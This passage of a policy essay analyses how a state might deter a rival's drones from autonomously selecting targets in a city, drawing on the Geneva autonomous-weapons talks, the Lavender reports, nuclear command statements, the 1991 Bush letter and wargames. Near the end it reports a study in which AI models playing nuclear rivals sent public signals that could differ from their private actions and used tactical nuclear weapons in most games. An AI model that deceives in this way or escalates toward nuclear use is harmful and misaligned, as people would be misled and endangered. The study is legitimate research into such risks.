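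Delegates agreed on the report's wording but not on its force. Before the report was adopted, Turkey, which exports armed drones, put on record that it creates no new legal obligations, does not require constant direct human control of a weapon, and does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), criticised the report for failing to reflect all the progress delegates had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

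### What selecting a target means

All these definitions rely on the word "select", and Sari found no authoritative account of what it involves. On one reading, selection includes both the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy vehicles, and the machine's discovery of a particular vehicle, so people and machines always share it. On another, selection means only the machine's part, and the definition leaves out everything people did beforehand.

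Military practice makes it hard to locate a single moment of choice. In NATO's procedure, political leaders first decide which sets of targets the forces may consider. Analysts find candidates and compile a file on each, others check the intelligence, and someone confirms that the object is a lawful target. Staff then rank the approved targets, and just before the attack the crew must confirm that what they see matches the file. Each step removes some candidates. A state could automate any one step and truthfully say that people still perform the rest.

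Sari uses two Israeli weapons to illustrate how people and machines divide the work of identifying targets. The Harpy is a munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store those radars' signatures, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then compares any signal it finds with the stored signatures and dives at the source if they match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250 bomb has a mode that compares its camera images with learned images of target types. The machine does more of the identification in this mode, because an object's appearance is a less direct sign of its military role than an air-defence radar's emissions.

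In both cases people choose the kind of target and the machine chooses the instance. Sari draws the boundary of autonomy between these two choices because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. Sari reads this as a duty about the particular object. On this reading, an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check, as far as feasible, whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari therefore urged the group to go back to "select and engage", with "select" understood to include identifying the specific object. The report adopted a few days later kept all three verbs.

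A can still use the idea to make its process line clearer, by requiring that a person has confirmed *the particular object* as the one to attack. B could then no longer satisfy the line by approving a category. But B could reply by quoting Sari, who does not think that leaving this step to a machine is necessarily unlawful. The ICRC holds that people must judge the lawfulness of every strike, and must do so when they activate the weapon. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found, so some verification must happen after activation, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine has to do it. Sari argues that if the ICRC's principle held in full, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself does not conclude.

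The disagreement affects how other governments would see A punishing B. On the ICRC's view, A could accuse B of leaving a legal judgement to software. On Sari's view, B might have complied with the law if it had tested the drone well and restricted its use sensibly, and A would be enforcing its own rule. A may still have good reasons for such a rule in a crowded city, but it should not present the rule as one that everyone already accepts.

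### When approval becomes a formality

Even the clearer process line assumes that a person who confirms a target has looked at it. *"Lavender"*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, provides the best-known evidence to the contrary, from the war in Gaza. It drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as software that rated how likely people were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found the software right about 90 percent of the time. After that, the officers said, the army allowed them to rely on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described the role as "a stamp of approval"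 and reported spending about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

At twenty seconds per name, an officer can review 180 names an hour. If the software is wrong about one name in ten, eighteen of those will be mistakes, and checking the person's sex will catch only the cases where the software has marked a woman. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. The interviews cannot show how common the twenty-second review was across the army, but they show how a force could record a human decision for every strike while relying on software for nearly all the choices.

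Lavender was a decision-support system, so the Geneva definition would not help much. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier draft would not cover such software, citing Israel's reported use of it in Gaza. Sari draws the same distinction, because the software does not itself apply force. A's process line would not help much either, because a person did confirm each target.

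A could try to define a real review as one in which the reviewer sees some evidence that did not come from the software, has the authority to refuse, and records the reasons for approving. These conditions are better than a minimum review time, which an officer could meet without examining the evidence. They would also give investigators something to examine if B ever opened its files. A reviewer who had approved a thousand targets and refused none would look suspicious, although very good software could produce the same record. Without access to B's files, however, A could not see the refusals or the reasons.

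### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known process line between major powers is a single sentence from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House summary, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of developing military AI prudently. The statement committed neither country to inspections and set no penalty for a breach.

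A commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons leaves open what counts as part of that decision. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports an incoming attack with 97 percent confidence, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A person makes the decision, but everything that person knows about the attack comes from the software. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Under that wording the software's warning would matter too, though the three governments did not list which actions are critical.

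The Lima sentence also doesn't define control. A leader who fears a surprise attack might switch on a system that launches missiles if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with headquarters. The leader could maintain that this was a human decision made in advance, much as B's officer might about the box on the map. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built something close to this, the Perimeter system, which was meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership died. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act. The Lima sentence doesn't settle whether such officers would control the decision or merely carry out the last step in a procedure.

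Only one of the two leaders who made the statement is still in office in 2026. Biden left in January 2025, and a sentence in a meeting summary does not bind a successor who chooses not to repeat it. The Geneva talks do not replace the statement, because their convention deals with conventional weapons. The statement may still have some value as a norm, because a government that openly handed the launch decision to software would contradict a principle that both countries have endorsed. Enforcing it would first require defining what it prohibits.

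### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty looked broad. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and nine had abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the five countries voting against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

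There were two plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol would have bound the states that joined it.

The conference adopted neither. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Supporters of a treaty gradually gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".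 By half past three, the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks were closed to the public, but other reports agree on the result. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Jurist, a legal news service, reported that of the two main opponents, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,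 who saw a "significant achievement" but conceded that the outcome could be viewed positively or negatively.

A will therefore have no agreed prohibition to enforce before 2028, and perhaps not then. It has to announce a line of its own and persuade others that it is reasonable. The October vote helps less than its size suggests, because those 163 countries asked for negotiations without endorsing any particular rule. If A was among the governments that resisted binding limits, B will also ask why it should accept a restriction that A would not accept for itself.

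The September report gives A some vocabulary for distinguishing between choosing a category of targets and choosing a specific target. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the report, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so if B took part, it cannot easily claim to be unaware of the distinction. This is a modest gain, but it addresses the misunderstanding over the box on the map, which was one of the most likely ways for A's warning to fail.

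### Precise lines and vague ones

After choosing the kind of line, A must decide how precisely to state it. The classic argument for precision comes from Schelling, who wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a child must have invented "salami tactics", the practice of taking something one thin slice at a time. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with its feet in. If the parent accepts that, the child stands up, then walks about, then goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is calling to it not to swim out of sight.

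B could treat the ring road in the same way. It might first let a drone follow a vehicle that an operator had already chosen, then let the drone finish the attack if jamming cut the link. Next, it might let the drone pick a similar vehicle if the original disappeared into a garage. After that, it could let drones search a street, and later a district. A would find it hard to start a crisis over any one of these changes, because each would differ so little from the practice it had just tolerated. Schelling added that a state testing a commitment will often pretend the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorised if it meets resistance. B could easily offer that excuse for an autonomous drone, and sometimes it would be true.

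Schelling also explained why some lines resist this treatment. In the Second World War, "no gas" was a simple rule that both sides could recognise without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A rule against drones choosing any target inside the ring road has some of that simplicity. If the rule allowed them to choose targets "in exceptional circumstances", B could claim every night that the exception applied.

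A precise definition has a drawback, which is that it tells the opponent what is still allowed. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it to mark the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make a weapon with further enrichment. Over the following year Iran kept its stock of that material below the limit, partly by converting some of it to another chemical form, but continued to install centrifuges. The line could be called a success because Iran did not cross it, or a failure because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing.

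Vagueness might discourage that sort of manoeuvre, since a cautious opponent that doesn't know where the line is will stay well back from it. It also suits leaders. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined a series of crises and concluded that leaders seldom make unambiguous threats because they want to keep their options open. But a bold opponent may read the uncertainty in its own favour, as the attackers of South Korea and Kuwait did. And vagueness may not protect the threatener's reputation. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria that his calculations would change if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used. Reports of small attacks followed in the spring of 2013, and it was unclear whether they amounted to "a whole bunch". That August a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama prepared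 air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them, and finally accepted a Russian-brokered deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. Despite the loose wording of his red line, critics accused him of failing to enforce it.

The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states get around red lines by looking for ones that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify, and taking what they can without triggering a war. His main case is the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city without firing on anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies over the barriers, leaving the Soviets to decide whether to shoot. Altman later found that attempts to seize whole countries became rare after 1945 but seizures of small pieces of territory continued, as one would expect if states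 aim for gains too small to fight over.

This evidence suggests that imprecision is dangerous, but it does not directly test A's problem. A state that seizes an island has to stay there in full view, whereas a drone strike is over in minutes and leaves doubt about how the drone was operated. Red lines that deterred every challenge are also hard to find, so any collection of crises probably makes red lines look weaker than they are. Precision is also only one of the qualities on Altman's list. The ten-minute rule for target reviews is precise, but it fails because A cannot verify it.

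A should therefore be exact about what it can observe and what B's commanders need to know to comply, such as the boundary and the rule that a person must confirm the particular object. To cover workarounds like the unarmed scout, A can add that any arrangement with the same result also counts as a violation, though this will cause some argument over what the same result is. A can be less specific about its response, because an uncertain penalty still gives B a reason to comply, but B cannot do so reliably unless it can tell what is permitted.

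## Fitting the threat and the assurance to the scenario

A can now state its rule clearly: inside the ring road, a person must confirm the particular object before one of B's drones attacks it. The rule won't influence anyone until A attaches consequences to it. A has to work out whose behaviour it wants to change, what those people would hate to lose, how to reach them, and what to promise them if they comply.

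### Whom to address

Several groups decide how B's drones behave over the city. The head of government and the defence minister approve the rules of engagement. The commander of the drone force decides whether a unit may switch to the autonomous mode when its radio link fails. Companies inside and outside B supply the recognition software and the chips that run it.

The ministers are the obvious people to address because they can give orders to everyone else. They care about B's trade, the war and staying in office. But leaders can misjudge threats. In *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, Schneider (2009) describes Saddam as so brutal to dissenters that his advisers told him only what he wanted to hear. According to Schneider, he went to war with the United States in 1991 believing that his army could hold its own.

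Threatening a leader's life may also lead that leader to delegate the authority to attack. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) quotes a recording from January 1991 in which Saddam Hussein arranged for someone else to order chemical and biological attacks if he was gone. A president of B who expected an assassination attempt might likewise hand more authority to commanders, or to software, and A's threat would then have caused the practice A wanted to prevent.

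A can also speak to commanders directly. Two days before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush told Iraqi soldiers not to destroy oil wells or obey orders to use weapons of mass destruction, and said that following orders would be no defence. The war was a poor test of this approach, because Iraq had no such weapons and invading troops quickly secured most of the wells. The approach still suits A's problem, because a drone commander has more say than a minister over what a unit does on a given night, and may care a good deal about being able to travel abroad after the war. But an officer who fears prosecution also has a reason to delete the log.

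Companies could be targets of A's threat or partners in carrying it out. Lonergan expects deterrence to depend on private firms in one of these roles, and warns that their interests may differ from those of governments. The firm that makes B's recognition software probably depends on B's defence contracts and will do what the ministry asks. Threatening it adds little unless it also has customers abroad. A foreign chip supplier is more likely to cooperate with A, since B may be a small part of its business. But even a supplier that cooperates may be unable to keep its products from B. In April 2022 the Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine, and both armies continued to get its drones through resellers.

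A foreign software company might do more, for instance by licensing its classifier only in a version that will not select targets inside the ring road. B's engineers could perhaps remove the restriction, but they would have to do it deliberately, which would be useful evidence later. But B might not regard such a company as independent of A. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

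In the example scenario, A should send its main threat to B's defence minister and the same text to the commander of the drone force, and should approach the foreign suppliers privately as partners. Threatening the suppliers at the start would antagonise the governments whose help A needs for sanctions.

### Choosing the instrument

Interceptors around the city would shoot down B's drones whether or not an operator had chosen the target. They would lower *q*, the chance that an autonomous attack succeeds, but they would also lower *s*, the value of the permitted alternative, by about as much. That protects people in the city without giving B much reason to prefer either mode. Jamming is worse, because it hurts the permitted drones more than the forbidden ones. Decoys might work better. A dummy armoured vehicle in an empty lot could draw in a drone that decides from a few camera frames, while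 an operator who had watched the lot for an hour might notice that nobody went near it. A would have to keep the decoys well away from people.

Sanctions can reach ministers, commanders and firms, and A can lift them if it learns that the apparent violation was a malfunction. But they take effect slowly. An embargo on image sensors may not ground any drones until B has used up its stock, and B will look for other sellers in the meantime. A can shorten the delay by negotiating with the supplying countries before it issues the warning.

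A military response, such as destroying the site that launched the drone, hurts B immediately and hits the unit responsible. However, A cannot undo it, and B may retaliate. A therefore needs better evidence for a military response than for an export ban, and should reserve military responses for repeated violations.

The remaining instrument is the loss of reciprocal restraint. If A is in the war, and its own drones also attack only objects that a person has confirmed, it can tell B that it will keep this restraint only as long as B does. By breaking it, B would lose a benefit it already has. The threat is believable because carrying it out would give A a military advantage. But carrying it out would also mean more autonomous attacks, and a mistaken accusation could end restraint on both sides, much as the mistaken bombing of London did in 1940. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions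 forbids its parties to attack civilians in reprisal, so A could drop only its extra rule about human confirmation, and would still have to aim at military targets and take precautions.

| Instrument | Mainly affects | Can A undo it after a mistake? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Drone commanders | Yes | Stop permitted drones too |
| Decoys | Drone commanders | Yes | May draw fire towards people |
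| Sanctions on parts and travel | Ministers, commanders, firms | Mostly | Slow |
| Strike on a launch site | The drone unit | No | Retaliation |
| Ending A's own restraint | Ministers | Partly | More autonomous attacks |

A should threaten to respond to the first violation it can establish by cutting off parts and banning the responsible officers from travelling. It should mention military action only as a response to a repeated violation. Decoys and shelters can go up before A gives any warning, since they work even if B ignores it.

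### Three warnings in one letter

On 9 January 1991, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait and an American-led coalition about to attack them, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein, which is reproduced in the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991). Bush demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait and warned it not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields, or support terrorism against coalition members. He threatened "the strongest possible response" to such acts without saying what that would be. The letter allows an unusual comparison because the same threat covered all three acts.

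Iraq defied two of the three warnings. It used no chemical or biological weapons, but it did destroy Kuwait's oil fields, setting fire to or damaging more than 750 of the country's 943 wells, according to the US Department of Defense. It also turned to terrorism, though ineffectually. The State Department's *Patterns of Global Terrorism* (1992) counted 275 incidents during the war, most of them minor, and found the Iraqi government directly involved in several. One was a bungled bombing of an American library in Manila, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Cites 70 Terrorist Acts Against Allies in January* (1991).

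All three came from the same sender on the same day, so the explanation must be something that differed between them. One possibility is the penalty. Baker told Aziz in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would also aim to remove the regime. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, although Bush had already decided against it. Iraqi officers captured in the war gave this explanation some support. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), most of them believed Saddam had expected an unacceptable American reaction to chemical attacks, but they were guessing at his reasons.

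The evidence from Saddam's own records is less favourable. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the researcher David Palkki reports that Saddam thought an American nuclear strike possible even if Iraq used no such weapons, and had Baghdad rehearse evacuations. He also believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Buch and Sagan add that Baker had earlier threatened to remove the regime if Iraq simply stayed in Kuwait. In the notation used for A and B, *c* was enormous, but Saddam may have thought *f* nearly as high as *r*, in which case the threat would have done little to deter him.

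Denial fits the pattern of outcomes better. Coalition troops had protective suits and had trained for chemical warfare against the Soviet bloc, and Schneider thinks this may have mattered as much as the nuclear hint. *Saddam's Failed Counterstrike* (Terrill, 1993) attributes the weakness of Iraqi terrorism to expelled diplomats, frozen bank accounts, pressure from other governments on the terrorist groups they sponsored, and Iraq's own lack of preparation. At the oil wells, Iraqi engineers had been laying explosives since August and nobody could stop them. But protective suits do not explain why Iraq fired dozens of conventional missiles at cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia but no chemical ones. Saddam also told his advisers that his chemical arsenal was 200 times as powerful as in the war with Iran. He was wrong, but if he believed it, the coalition's protective equipment is unlikely to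 have deterred him.

The third explanation is that Saddam was saving the weapons for an emergency. In the recordings he speaks of using them only in case of great necessity, and after his capture he said that Iraq had not used them because its sovereignty had not been threatened. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so the emergency never came. The plan for the oil wells also depended on a condition, Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait, which was met. This account explains why Saddam carried out his plan for the wells but did not use the weapons, without assuming that Bush's letter had any effect.

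Historians using the captured records disagree about how much deterrence contributed to Iraq's restraint. In *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, Golov (2013) concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal part. Palkki thinks deterrence did succeed, through a combination of factors. Their views may differ less than they seem to. If Saddam kept his chemical weapons to protect his regime, and refrained from using them because the regime survived, then the coalition's limited war aims restrained him more than its threats did.

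Bush's letter did not offer that assurance. He promised that Iraq's armed forces would escape destruction if Iraq left Kuwait, but made no promise about what would happen if it stayed and fought without chemical weapons. Once the war began, the letter offered Saddam nothing for heeding its other warnings. A could repeat this mistake if it combined its rule on drones with a demand that B lift the siege. B might refuse to lift the siege and then see no point in keeping its operators. A should promise not to impose the penalties for breaking the rule as long as B follows it, even while the two governments remain enemies over everything else.

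Bush and his advisers also made later threats less credible by admitting in their memoirs that the nuclear hint had been a bluff. Schneider points out that Saddam was still in power when the memoirs were published. Iraq faced no immediate punishment for the oil fires beyond the war already under way, although a UN commission later made it pay Kuwait's state oil company $14.7 billion.

### Delivering the warning

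Aziz read Bush's letter in Geneva and refused to take it. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout* reported that he complained the letter did not address Saddam with proper respect. The White House published the letter three days later, after large parts had appeared in the press, so Iraqi officials could have read it. But Saddam told his interrogators years later that he had not known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. He may have been lying, since he had reasons to say this. A can still guard against such a misunderstanding by using two channels, such as its ambassador and a neutral government, and by asking B's officers to repeat the rule in their own words.

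The message could be short: *Inside the line on the attached map, a person must confirm each object before your drones attack it. If your forces break this rule, we will cut off parts for your drones and bar those responsible from our territory. If they follow it, we will do neither, whatever our other disagreements, and we will follow the same rule over your towns.* A can first deliver the message privately so that B can comply without appearing to give in. A should publish the rule soon afterwards, because other governments can support it only if they know about it.

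Timing also matters. The hotline message to Moscow on 31 October 2016 followed several earlier warnings. The CIA's director had warned his Russian counterpart in August, and President Obama had confronted Vladimir Putin in September. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and begun to release them, so Obama was asking Russia to stop an operation already under way. Senior officials later told the Senate Intelligence Committee, for its report *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, that Russia took little or no further action after the warnings. But the committee found that Russia kept releasing stolen emails and running covert social media campaigns until election day. The officials may have been thinking of attacks on voting machines or voter rolls, which they feared most and which did not disrupt the vote.

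The committee, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *READ*, also found that the government had not been well placed to respond with a full range of policy options. The United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions in late December, weeks after the election. In Vote Smart's *Rubio, Colleagues Criticize Response to Russian Interference in 2016 Election*, Senator Marco Rubio and several colleagues argued that a delayed and ineffective response had enabled further Russian aggression. Whether or not a faster response would have worked, A can avoid this difficulty by preparing its export bans before it sends the warning.

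The 2021 warning was more orderly. In May of that year, criminals thought to be based in Russia attacked the company that runs the Colonial fuel pipeline, shutting the pipeline down for days. At a summit in Geneva in June, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 "entities" that should be off limits to attack, as Biden recounted in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021). CyberScoop (2021) explained that these were sectors, from energy to water, and reported that the two leaders had agreed to have experts work out exactly what was off limits. Biden also asked Putin how he would feel if criminals in Florida or Maine attacked the pipelines from Russia's oil fields.

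Less than three weeks later, the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and through it as many as 1,500 businesses. In September another gang, BlackMatter, locked the computers of New Cooperative, a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative protested that food and agriculture were on the protected list, and the gang replied that the cooperative did not fall under the rules. In January 2022 Russia arrested fourteen alleged members of REvil at the US government's request, but cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

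Putin had received a clear message, but the hackers worked for themselves. Biden was in effect demanding that Russia police them, and the arrests suggest that it could when it wanted to. B could be in a similar position if an allied militia flew the drones. A would then have to say whether it would hold B responsible for drones that B supplied but does not command.

### Have specific cyberattacks been easier to deter?

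These cases give only weak support to Lonergan's view that states have deterred specific cyberattacks better than cyberattacks in general. In 2016 the warnings came late, and officials could say only that things had not got worse. Biden's list was less specific than it looked, because its 16 sectors cover most of the economy, including commercial facilities, food, finance and information technology. If the list failed, its breadth may be one reason, which would support Lonergan's view. But it may also have failed because Biden could not threaten the criminals through their own government.

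The comparison is also unfair to general deterrence. Suppose a standing threat discourages 95 of the 100 serious attacks that a rival would otherwise carry out in a year. Five still occur, and commentators conclude that cyber deterrence does not work. Now suppose a president warns a rival against one specific attack that the rival had only a 10 percent chance of carrying out. Nine times in ten, the warning will look like a success even if it had no effect. To test the claim, a researcher would need to know how likely each attack would have been without the warning, and governments seldom know this even about their own attacks.

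A's case for a specific warning therefore rests on the practical advantages of a narrow rule, not on the cyber record.

### What AI changes

States have often deterred rivals by parading missiles or sailing a fleet past a coast. Lonergan points out that military AI is difficult to display this way because it is opaque and states have an incentive to keep it secret. In 2021, Biden could only hint at US cyber capability, saying that Putin knew it was significant but "doesn't know exactly what it is" (S&P Global, 2021). Governments can also acknowledge such capabilities after using them, as the United States did after operations against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Doing so may make the next threat more believable, but it also tells opponents what to look for.

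A will find its ability to identify a violation the hardest thing to display. Suppose A's engineers discover that B's drones fly slightly straighter in autonomous mode. B will respect the rule more if it believes that A can tell the modes apart, but if A reveals how, B will program its drones to wobble in that mode. A could instead privately tell B the date and mode of three past flights without explaining how it knew. B's commanders might still work out the method, so A should not do this often.

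Lonergan's worry about assurance in nuclear command extends to any automated response that arrives too fast to halt. But speed and delegation can also make a threat more credible, and an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies this point to aggressors. For example, Russia might invade a NATO member such as Estonia and threaten a nuclear attack if the alliance intervened. This threat would normally be hard to believe, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction, but automating the launch might make it more believable. In survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, automated nuclear threats were more credible in some circumstances. However, the participants were responding to a written scenario, and real ministers would also have to judge whether anyone could still switch the system off.

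Suppose, for illustration, that officials at A review each strike, so that *r* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1. If software instead imposed the penalty as soon as a drone hit anything inside the ring road, *r* might rise to 0.95 and *f* to 0.45. The difference would still be 0.5, so B would be no more deterred, but A would punish it far more often for strikes that B's operators had properly confirmed. Automation helps A only if it raises *r* more than it raises *f*.

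### What players did in wargames

Few real crises have involved autonomous weapons on both sides, so researchers have turned to wargames. In an early example, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND had people play out an imagined conflict between countries that all had AI and autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their own systems had. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

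This was one exploratory game, so it cannot show how often such escalation would occur. But its players' use of autonomy settings suggests a problem for A. If B turned on the autonomous mode to show that it would not back down, it would come close to violating A's rule. A could not see the setting, so it might not receive the message until a drone fired.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran in 2023. In it, 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional country, Green, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening an ally. All the players faced the same crisis, but the organisers randomly divided them into two groups, told one how advanced Purple's AI was, and left the other uncertain. Each player then chose three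 responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

CSIS takes this as evidence against the belief that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is thin, because with 29 players only a large difference would have shown up. More importantly, the CSIS game tested only whether knowing about a rival's AI changed how players behaved, whereas in the RAND game autonomous systems took part in the fighting. The CSIS organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so no algorithm could surprise the players. It is quite possible that both results are right, and that experienced officials stay calm when they read about an opponent's AI but lose control of events once autonomous systems start shooting. The CSIS players saw one way this loss of control might begin. They wanted to send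 more surveillance aircraft, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake the flights for preparations to attack.

In more recent games, AI models have played the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 play nuclear-armed rivals against each other in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. When a model used them, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. Payne calls this a failure of deterrence, but making an opponent back down after an attack is closer to compellence, which Schelling considered harder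 than deterrence.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these games, and the older models' choices may reflect the rules of the game or their training data as much as what would happen in a real crisis. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls for calibrating AI players and running analytic games many times so that researchers can measure such effects. Payne's results matter to A mainly if B's ministers start asking a model for advice. A threat that would otherwise frighten a minister might then reach him with the model's assessment that A is bluffing.

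None of these experiments tested a warning against a specific use of AI. A useful experiment would give half the players a precise rule about drones and the other half a vague one, then show both groups the same ambiguous strike.

### When A uses similar systems

B will look at A's own practice before it takes the warning seriously. If A were the United States, B could quote American critics. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision by a person "on the loop" turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because people trust the machine and have too little time. It cites press reports that the Pentagon used AI, including Anthropic's Claude, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, and that it used AI in strikes on Iran during a dispute with Anthropic. These reports do not show that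 autonomous weapons chose targets in cities, but they would make it easy for B to accuse A of hypocrisy.

The accusation would affect some instruments more than others. A missing image sensor grounds B's drones whatever A's army does. But other governments will be slower to join an embargo in support of a rule that A ignores, and A cannot threaten to abandon a restraint it never practised. Double standards also lower *s*. If A's drones can find and attack targets in B's towns without an operator while B's drones need one, complying puts B at a military disadvantage.

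A can still own the capability it forbids others to use. Nuclear powers have always tried to deter nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. A would probably be in the strongest position if it had autonomous drones and visibly kept them out of cities.

### Making restraint believable

A must make B believe both that it will not punish B for complying and that it will follow its own rule. Patell and Guest examine a much harder version of this problem, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival and wants to convince them that it will not use it that way. They divide the solutions into costly signals, which a government that meant to cheat would have to sacrifice a lot to send, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make cheating difficult or impossible.

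There are four types of costly signal. A government ties its hands by arranging to suffer a loss if it breaks its promise, for instance by making the promise in public. It sinks costs by paying something at the start that it cannot recover. Instalment costs fall due over time, whatever the government later does, and reducible costs can be partly earned back by keeping its word. A could tie its hands by publishing its orders to its drone crews. It could also train two thousand extra operators, an expense that pays off only if A continues to need a person for every target.

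Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a country that would keep a promise today may see little to lose by breaking it once it has become much stronger. This obstacle is smaller for A, because autonomous drones over one city would not let it dominate the region, so an ordinary loss of reputation might outweigh what it gained by cheating. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and their intentions change. B may trust A's present defence minister and still expect the next one to withdraw the orders. Public promises help only if somebody punishes a leader for breaking them, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so on behalf of a foreign adversary. A might do better to make its promise to its allies, whose cooperation it needs for the embargo. It could agree with them that the embargo lapses if A's own drones break the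 rule.

A foreclosure guarantee would remove A's means of using autonomous drones, so B would not have to judge A's intentions. A could deploy near the front only drones that lack the processor needed to recognise targets. Leaving out the processor would be more convincing than deleting the software, which technicians could reinstall overnight, and B could check for it by examining the drones it shot down. But with only these drones at the front, A would have no autonomous ones at hand to answer a violation. It could keep some in a depot several days away, which would give B time to object if A started to move them.

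## Finding out whether the forbidden use took place

B could verify A's promise by opening a downed drone and checking whether the processor is missing. A has a harder job because B has not agreed to leave anything out. B's drones may carry a radio, a camera and a processor, so after the strike on the market A has to find out how B was using them.

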